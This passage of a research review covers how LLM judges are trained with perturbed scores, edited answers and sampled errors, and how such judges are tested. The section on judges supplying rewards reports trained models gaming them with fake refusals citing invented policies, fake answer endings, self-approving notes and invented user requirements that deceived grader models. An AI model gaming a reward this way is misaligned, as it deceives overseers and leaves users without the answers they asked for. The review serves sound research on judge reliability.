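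Across combinations of image or video generators and ways of using them, the trained judges' average scores correlated with average human scores at 0.955 for still images and 0.851 for video. A prompted judge with access to measurement tools reached 0.937 and 0.800. But Shi and colleagues first trained their judges by imitation, and they report no version with a right-or-wrong reward, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the distance formula. Correlations between averages are also weak evidence about errors on single items.

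*Think-J* includes a small test of a reward based on distance. Besides giving a verdict, the judge rates how strongly it prefers the better answer, from 1 to 3, and part of the reward depends on how far this rating is from a reference rating. (As printed, the formula adds this distance to the reward, which would favour larger errors, so presumably the implementation subtracts it.) With a weight of 0.2, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.5% for a 32B judge but fell from 85.3% to 84.5% for a 7B judge. With a weight of 0.5, it fell to 74.8% for the 32B judge and 78.3% for the 7B judge. Huang and colleagues kept the scale short because the judge tended to push its scores to the extremes during training. Rewarding distance evidently needs care, especially when it competes with a reward for the verdict.

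### Changing the answer

All of these methods need reference scores or labels, which usually come from people. A developer who changes the answer can create the label at the same time.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method. A language model is given a user's instruction and a normal answer, then writes a slightly different instruction and a good answer to that one. For example, it might change "Why does the Moon have phases?" to "Why does the Moon have eclipses?" and write an excellent explanation of the Earth's shadow. That explanation is a wrong answer to the original question, but it is as fluent and well organised as the right one.

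Wang and colleagues then trained the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to compare the two answers. For each pair, they sampled up to 15 evaluations from the judge and trained it to imitate one that preferred the normal answer. If none did, they discarded the pair. They repeated the procedure with the improved judge, which could judge more of the pairs correctly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five, without any human preference labels. Training on HelpSteer2's human labels instead gave 85.6% after one round but only 87.0% after four.

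They compared this with asking a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. The judge then reached 80.7%, against 83.8% with altered instructions. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a model asked for a bad answer makes it bad in obvious ways, such as being vague or careless. The judge can then reject it without comparing it with the instruction. GLIDER's request for reasoning by "a bad annotator" carries the same risk. Still, training on the directly requested answers produced more than half of the improvement over the untrained judge that altered instructions did.

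The labels from this recipe can be wrong, because if the change to the instruction is small, the second answer may serve the original user just as well. The recipe also shows only which answer is better, so it can't replace score perturbation when the problem is that scores are too high or too low.

For a judge that scores single answers, changing the answer has another use. Take answer A, which deserves a 4, and add a sentence that blames the phases on the Earth's shadow. Suppose the new answer, A′, deserves a 2. The honest evaluation of A′ is a wrong evaluation of A, and the honest evaluation of A is a wrong evaluation of A′:

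| Answer | Chosen evaluation | Rejected evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finds no wrong cause, gives a 4 | Criticises the shadow sentence, gives a 2 |
| A′ | Criticises the shadow sentence, gives a 2 | Finds no wrong cause, gives a 4 |

Each evaluation is chosen once and rejected once. A judge that ignores the answer raises the margin on one pair by as much as it lowers the margin on the other, so its average loss can't fall below 0.693, whatever number, tone or writing style it prefers. Including both orders has the same effect for comparisons, but score perturbation alone can't achieve it for single answers. The drawback is that someone has to decide how many points the added mistake is worth.

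### What altered answers teach a reward model

Even when the two evaluations are perfectly balanced, the answers can still differ in ways unrelated to quality. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, studied this with image captions. Their model is a very small scalar reward model, not a judge. It adds a few thousand trained parameters to a frozen model that reads images and text. They trained it to score a real caption higher than a rejected one, and varied where the rejected captions came from.

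In their main method, a script changes a single fact in most of the rejected captions, such as a colour, number, size or position. A red fence becomes a blue one, and everything else stays the same. The script produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. Two other sources of rejected captions worked badly:

- Captions of other images were easy to reject. The model got 99% of the training pairs right, but on the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench it did worse than the untrained model, because it had learned a shortcut based on length and style.
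- Captions written by a language model differed from the human captions in author, length and style as well as in accuracy. A reward model trained on those pairs scored 36% on the same benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. When it had to choose among several captions for an image, it favoured those that mentioned more objects that weren't there.

Li and colleagues explain this with a version of the ratio that governs content-blind rules. In an idealised form of their training, the best possible score for an answer y is

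s(y) = (1/β) × log[p(y) / q(y)] + constant

where p(y) is how often y appears among the real answers, given the image and the prompt, and q(y) is how often it appears among the altered ones. The formula doesn't mention quality. If the altered answers are shorter, blander or by a different author, those differences raise or lower the score just as a factual error does. A developer who used evaluations of unrelated answers as rejected evaluations would have the same problem, since the judge could reject them by topic.

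Even small differences in length can matter. Two thirds of the edited captions were the same length as the originals, and the others were about 5% shorter. The resulting models still used length, but in opposite directions. On a group of safety and bias questions where length reveals the answer, a 2B model scored 99.8% and an 8B model scored 18.7%.

Reward models with similar overall scores can differ in the errors they recognise. Li and colleagues divided their edits by how easily CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, could detect them. They trained one reward model on the most detectable quarter and another on the least detectable. The two scored 59.7% and 60.3%, respectively, on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On a second benchmark, the model trained on the most detectable edits scored 72.0% on hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored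 78.4% and 56.8%.

With the same number of pairs, training on edited captions improved the frozen model's score by 3 to 5 points more than training on RLAIF-V, an existing collection of preference pairs. But RLAIF-V did much better when the whole model was trained, so the advantage may not carry over to judges, since training a judge usually changes all its parameters.

Finally, they replaced the edits with errors sampled from a model. An image-captioning model wrote several captions for each image, a simple program checked them for objects that weren't in the image, and they trained the reward model to score the correct ones higher. Together with similar pairs of right and wrong answers to questions, this gave only 3,462 training pairs. Using the new reward model to pick captions lowered the share of captions with invented objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the captioning model's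 default output. The reward models trained on edits had not lowered it. On the second benchmark, the new model was less accurate than those models, at 61.5% compared with 66.9% and 68.2%. The same program checked the training captions and measured the improvement, so the result applies only to invented objects, not to accuracy in general.

Planted errors are not too easy for current judges to catch. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, changed one visual claim in otherwise fluent reasoning about an image and had nine judges score both versions. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o gave the correct version the higher score 65% of the time and Gemini-3.5-Flash 87%. A judge that couldn't see the image would do so at most 50% of the time.

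### When to perturb the scores anyway

Score perturbation is hardest to justify when the developer has reference scores and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. A reward based on the distance between the judge's score and the reference score uses the same data, needs no rule for making wrong scores, and stops adjusting the judge once it scores an answer correctly. Score perturbation is also a poor choice if the judge overlooks mistakes in the answers, in which case sampled errors or edited answers are better.

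Perturbing scores makes more sense as a supplement to sampling. A developer can sample a few evaluations of each answer, use any real errors, and perturb the score only where all the samples agree. This keeps the hard answers in the data with almost no extra work. To keep a pair's source from becoming a clue for the judge, the developer should give perturbed evaluations the same format as sampled ones and check that neither source produces certain scores too often.

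A developer has little reason to sample from a judge that outputs only a score, because a single pass gives the judge's probability for each of the five scores, and the developer can reject the most probable wrong one. If the reference score is 3 and the judge gives probabilities of 2%, 8%, 70%, 15% and 5% to the scores from 1 to 5, the rejected score is 4. With eight samples, all of them would be 3 about 6% of the time, leaving no wrong score to reject, while this method always finds one. This method still perturbs the reference score, but the judge's own errors determine the size and direction of the change.

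Changing only the score and keeping the rationale the same is also the most direct way to fix a judge whose rationales are sound but whose scores don't follow from them. A sampled wrong evaluation usually has different reasoning too, so the developer can't tell whether the judge learned from the reasoning or the score.

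## When manufactured errors differ from real ones

A rule can attach a wrong score to any answer, but a judge makes mistakes on particular answers for particular reasons. If a judge gives answer B a 4, it has probably overlooked the sentence about the Earth's shadow. It will tend to overrate other answers that confidently state a wrong cause, and it may score everything else correctly. Its rationale for the 4 will read like its other rationales. A rule that adds two points also gives answer B a 4, but it adds two points to sound answers too.

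Suppose a judge overrates one answer in five by two points, always because it misses a factual error, and scores the rest correctly. For each answer, the developer picks one of the four wrong scores at random as the rejected score. This matches the judge's own score for a quarter of the overrated answers, so only 5% of the training pairs contain a mistake the judge actually makes. In 80% of the pairs, the judge would have scored the answer correctly.

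No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical judges on swapped, raised and lowered scores and compared how they handle real errors. The experiments below are indirect evidence because they plant errors in other kinds of text, test judges that learned in other ways, or alter verdicts without training a judge.

### Where judges miss mistakes

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges that can read images miss planted mistakes. They started with 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generators. Gemini models produced good answers and images, then introduced 40 kinds of mistake, such as turning a red car blue or making a shadow point towards the light. Human reviewers checked the results, which came to more than 4,000 altered answers and images.

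Four strong models then acted as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. A judge that scored one answer at a time missed a mistake if the score stayed the same. A judge that compared two missed it if it failed to prefer the original. The table gives the range across the four judges:

| How the judge graded | Missed in text answers | Missed in images |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, plain prompt | 32–44% | 46–55% |
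| One answer, general rubric | 37–48% | 46–56% |
| One answer, separate scores for named aspects | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Two answers, plain prompt | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Two answers, separate verdicts for named aspects | 12–16% | 18–26% |

The judges missed some kinds of mistake more than others. When scoring text answers one at a time, they were worst at noticing wrong objects or attributes and small shifts in meaning. With images, they had the most trouble with physically impossible scenes and the least with clashing styles and unfinished parts. A rule that moves every score by the same amount treats all these mistakes alike.

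Some of the mistakes that count as caught may have been caught by chance. The researchers also kept some changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases. With the plain prompt, the four judges left a text answer's score unchanged for 43% to 50% of these harmless changes, not much more than the 32% to 44% for real mistakes. Scores evidently often change for no reason, and the measure doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall.

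Khan and colleagues also had another model search the Gemini judge's written justifications for any mention of an error. Counting those mentions caught only slightly more mistakes than the scores alone. When this judge's score didn't reflect a mistake, its justification usually didn't mention the mistake either. A training pair with one rationale and two scores can only fix the less common failure, where the judge points out the mistake but deducts nothing for it. This happened more often when the judge scored single answers than when it compared two.

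### Equal numbers of wrong verdicts

Judges are also less reliable on borderline cases. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three separate verdicts on whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric. Two verdicts on the same question agreed 94.9% of the time on average, but only 88.9% of the time on uncertain criteria, which between 10% and 90% of the sampled answers met. When two yes-or-no verdicts on the same question differ, one must be wrong, so such errors are at least twice as common on uncertain criteria. These figures don't include errors that the judge repeats every time.

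The same paper tests whether the location of errors matters when their number stays the same. It compares two ways of turning verdicts into a reward. The simpler one is the share of criteria the answer meets. The other uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. This method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, then finds the overall quality that best explains all the verdicts.

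The researchers flipped verdicts in eight ways, all with the same expected number of flips. They then compared the pushes that GRPO would derive from the altered verdicts with those from the unaltered ones, on a scale where 100% means the same direction. These are the differences between the two rewards for five of the eight ways, at a corruption level of 0.20:

| Where the flips fall | Item response reward minus simple share |
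|---|---|
| All criteria, both directions | −0.8 points |
| All criteria, only towards "met" | +0.7 points |
| Longer answers, only towards "met" | −1.2 points |
| A fixed 30% of criteria, both directions | +5.1 points |
| Criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 points |

A developer who tested the two rewards with evenly scattered errors would choose the simple share, but one who concentrated the errors on 30% of the criteria would choose the item response reward, which did better in all 19 combinations of dataset, model and group size. The item response reward probably gives less weight to the corrupted criteria because their verdicts no longer match the rest. But when the errors favour long answers, many verdicts on the same answer are wrong together, and the method presumably treats their agreement as a sign of quality.

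Neither reward was robust to the concentrated errors. On the medical data, the similarity to the unaltered pushes fell to 49.7% for the simple share and 55.7% for the item response reward. Yazdani and colleagues didn't train a judge on the flipped verdicts, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about DPO. But it does show that which of two methods looks better can depend on where a fixed number of errors falls, and a uniform score perturbation tests only one arrangement.

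### Covering every error is not enough

A developer might try to fix the mismatch by closely imitating a model's real errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained models on correct worked solutions, looked at the mistakes the models still made, and wrote a program to make similar ones. For example, half of the program's mistakes in addition steps were wrong carries.

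They then trained new versions of the models on solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four planted errors. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each wrong step. The loss covered the sentence and the correction but not the wrong step, so the models would learn to catch errors without learning to make them.

The imitation was very close. For each model, the researchers took 100 multiplication solutions that contained a real error and had the program generate 10,000 wrong steps at the same point. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 99.0% for Gemma-3-1B and 96.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. Yet the trained models recognised far fewer real errors than planted ones:

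| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen did best on multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of the real errors there, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original wrong step. The training improved final accuracy by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for two models and nothing for Gemma.

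Wu and colleagues conclude that the training errors have to match the ones a model makes in context. This is probably because a planted error usually replaces a step the model would have got right, so the model's own calculation contradicts the text. When the model made the error itself, its calculation agrees with the text. Similarly, a judge can easily reject a 4 if it has noticed the Earth's shadow in answer B, but has no reason to if it missed the shadow.

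Covering every possible error is even less reassuring for scores than for arithmetic. A five-point scale allows only 20 combinations of a right score and a wrong one, so a random rule will soon produce them all, but it doesn't match them to the answers where a judge makes those errors.

Still, the experiment is a harder test than score perturbation needs to pass. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned by imitation, and had to recover from a mistake in an unfinished solution. A judge trained with DPO only has to become less likely to write the wrong score, and it may do so without being able to recognise its own errors.

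The researchers also tried prompting language models to produce more natural errors. The output often pointed out its own mistake or contained an implausible one. Developers face the same difficulty with rationales for wrong scores. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) offers some evidence that plausibility matters. Its method rewards a model for writing wrong solutions that look right, then uses them as the rejected responses in DPO.

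With the full reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 34.5 on tests similar to its training data. Without a reward model's rating of the wrong solutions, the average fell to 32.3. Leaving out the check on those solutions' format lowered it further, to 31.5, perhaps because the model could then reject a badly formatted solution without following its reasoning. The experiment tested problem solving, but a judge could take the same shortcut with badly formatted evaluations.

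### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

Errors sampled from a real model can also become a poor match, because the answers a judge has to grade keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to hard mathematics problems. A teacher model wrote the evaluations, and the researchers sorted them into right and wrong, so the wrong ones were sampled errors.

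One training set contained solutions by older or weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and the other by newer or stronger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained three base models on each set in three ways: by imitation, with DPO, and with the two losses combined.

Judges seem to do best on the kind of answer they trained on. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Even if the stronger models' solutions are harder to judge, that can't fully explain the drop, because eight of the nine judges trained on them did worse on the weaker models' solutions, by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

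The choice of loss affected how much a judge gained from up-to-date answers. When the researchers switched the training set from the weaker models' solutions to the stronger models', accuracy on the stronger models' solutions rose by these amounts:

| Training | Gain from up-to-date answers |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.3 to 2.0 points |
| DPO | 4.3 to 7.0 points |
| DPO with imitation | 4.0 to 7.6 points |

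A developer may not have to start again. For two of the three base models, the old DPO judge came within one point of a newly trained judge after further training on the stronger models' solutions. For the third, Llama-3.1-8B, the new judge was 3.3 points better.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also more accurate on new answers to questions they had seen in training than on answers to unseen questions, by up to 10.2 points. The gap was usually smallest for judges trained by imitation alone, so part of what the others learned from DPO was apparently specific to the training questions.

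Singh and colleagues tested only comparisons and didn't alter any verdicts, so their figures don't apply to perturbed scores. The problem of old answers still applies, because a perturbed pair is built around an answer that some model once wrote. Replacing the pairs takes little work, but someone must score the newer answers first. A judge will also look better in testing than in use if it is tested on its training questions or on answers from the same models that wrote its training answers.

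### When the judge supplies the reward

Where the errors fall matters even more when a judge's scores train another model. Suppose the judge gives an undeserved extra point to a quarter of all answers, and half of all answers end with a confident claim of success. If the extra points fall at random, answers with and without the claim both gain 0.25 points on average. If they all go to answers with the claim, those answers gain 0.5 points on average and the others gain nothing. The judge makes the same number of errors of the same size in both cases, but in the second the model is rewarded for making the claim.

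Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed such training for up to 1,200 steps in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce them.

Some of these judges output only a score and learned by imitation. Others reasoned before scoring, and learned first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then through GRPO, with a reward that falls with the square of the scoring error. Each judge then supplied the reward for training other models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results as a check.

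All the score-only judges, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, failed as rewards. Most of the models trained on a judge's scores eventually earned the full 9 points from that judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the starting model prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but the answers were bad. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the user's request and cite an invented policy against it. It then wrote a line that appeared to end the answer and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. The researchers read more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. gpt-oss-120b didn't detect it even after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

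The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which grades the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark and was not used in the training. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on difficult general prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. It inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

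A developer who had only measured how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers would not have seen this coming. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100 so that 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement | Models trained on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b, won by deception |
| 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | High scores only from their own judge |
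| 8B, imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | High scores only from their own judge |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | High scores only from their own judge |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | High scores only from their own judge |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still failed. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet the models trained with them were very different.

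None of these judges was trained on perturbed scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether perturbation makes a judge easier or harder to exploit. But it suggests that good results on ordinary answers with altered scores would be weak evidence that a judge is safe to use as a reward. Training pushes a model toward answers that the judge overrates, and these can be unlike anything in an ordinary set of answers, as the fake refusals were.

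Perturbing the scores of such answers would help only if the reference scores were right. Suppose gpt-oss-120b supplies the reference scores and gives a fake refusal a 9. If the developer lowers that score to a 7 for the rejected evaluation, the pair teaches the judge to prefer the 9. Liu and colleagues recognised the deception only because they read the answers themselves.

### Testing on a perturbation the judge hasn't seen

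Before language models became judges, researchers were training graders on one kind of manufactured error and testing them on another. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues did this with programs that score school essays. They altered essays by adding song lyrics or false facts, deleting or reordering sentences, or breaking the grammar. One open-source program, EASE, scored about 82% of the altered essays higher than the originals. In a survey of 200 people, 92% of ratings for essays with added lyrics were lower than those for the originals.

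The researchers then retrained the programs on equal numbers of original and altered essays. Each altered essay's target score was its original score minus the average points people had deducted for that alteration, such as two points for broken grammar. They tested each program on the alteration it had trained on and on different ones. They report marginal gains, with the largest effects on the alteration used in training.

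This evidence is weak because the results appear only in plots. The text also describes it as an improvement when a larger share of altered essays get higher scores, although this is a failure under the paper's own definitions. Kabra and colleagues altered the essays rather than the evaluations, but their design would suit score perturbation well.

A developer could train three judges that score two answers at once. Each judge would learn from two of the perturbations, and the developer would test it on the remaining one. With balanced positions, a judge that had learned only from the numbers would give itself away:

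| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy of a judge that uses only the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped and raised scores | Lowered scores | Near 0%, because it prefers low totals |
| Swapped and lowered scores | Raised scores | Near 0%, because it prefers high totals |
| Raised and lowered scores, in equal numbers | Swapped scores | About 50%, because both totals are the same |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the chosen evaluation a higher probability than the rejected one. A judge that compares the scores with the answers should do well in every row. The three training sets should use the same answers, rationales and number of pairs. The test answers should come from new questions and include some by newer models.

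The developer should also tune all three judges equally. For *Atla Selene Mini*, Atla tried three learning rates, two weights for the likelihood term and two settings for weight decay, which discourages large parameters. If the developer ran such a search for only one judge, that judge's gains from better settings could be mistaken for gains from a better perturbation.

The more important test uses sampled errors, which the developer can collect much as Yu and colleagues did for training. But several unrelated models should write the test evaluations, so that a judge can't do well just by recognising one model's habits. People should supply the reference scores, ideally with two people scoring each answer.

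Accuracy on these errors needs a breakdown by how far off the rejected score is and in which direction. In the invented example below, which uses single answers for simplicity, 80% of the sampled errors are too generous. One judge mainly prefers low scores, and the other reads the answers:

| Rejected score | Share of sampled errors | Judge that prefers low scores | Judge that reads the answers |
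|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more points too low | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| One point too low | 10% | 24% | 64% |
| One point too high | 40% | 76% | 64% |
| Two or more points too high | 40% | 90% | 76% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The overall accuracy is the same, but the judge that prefers low scores fails badly whenever the rejected score is too low. A test set of 1,000 sampled errors would have about 100 in each of the two rarer groups, so the standard error of the accuracy in each group would be at most five percentage points. That is small enough to reveal a difference like this.

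Choosing between two finished evaluations is easier than writing a good one, just as Qwen recognised many more multiplication errors than it corrected. So the judges should also score the test answers themselves, and the developer should report the signed error for each reference score. Comparing them with a fourth judge, trained only to imitate the chosen evaluations, would show whether the perturbed scores added anything. Four judges at the scale of *Atla Selene Mini* would need about 512 GPU hours, before any tuning.
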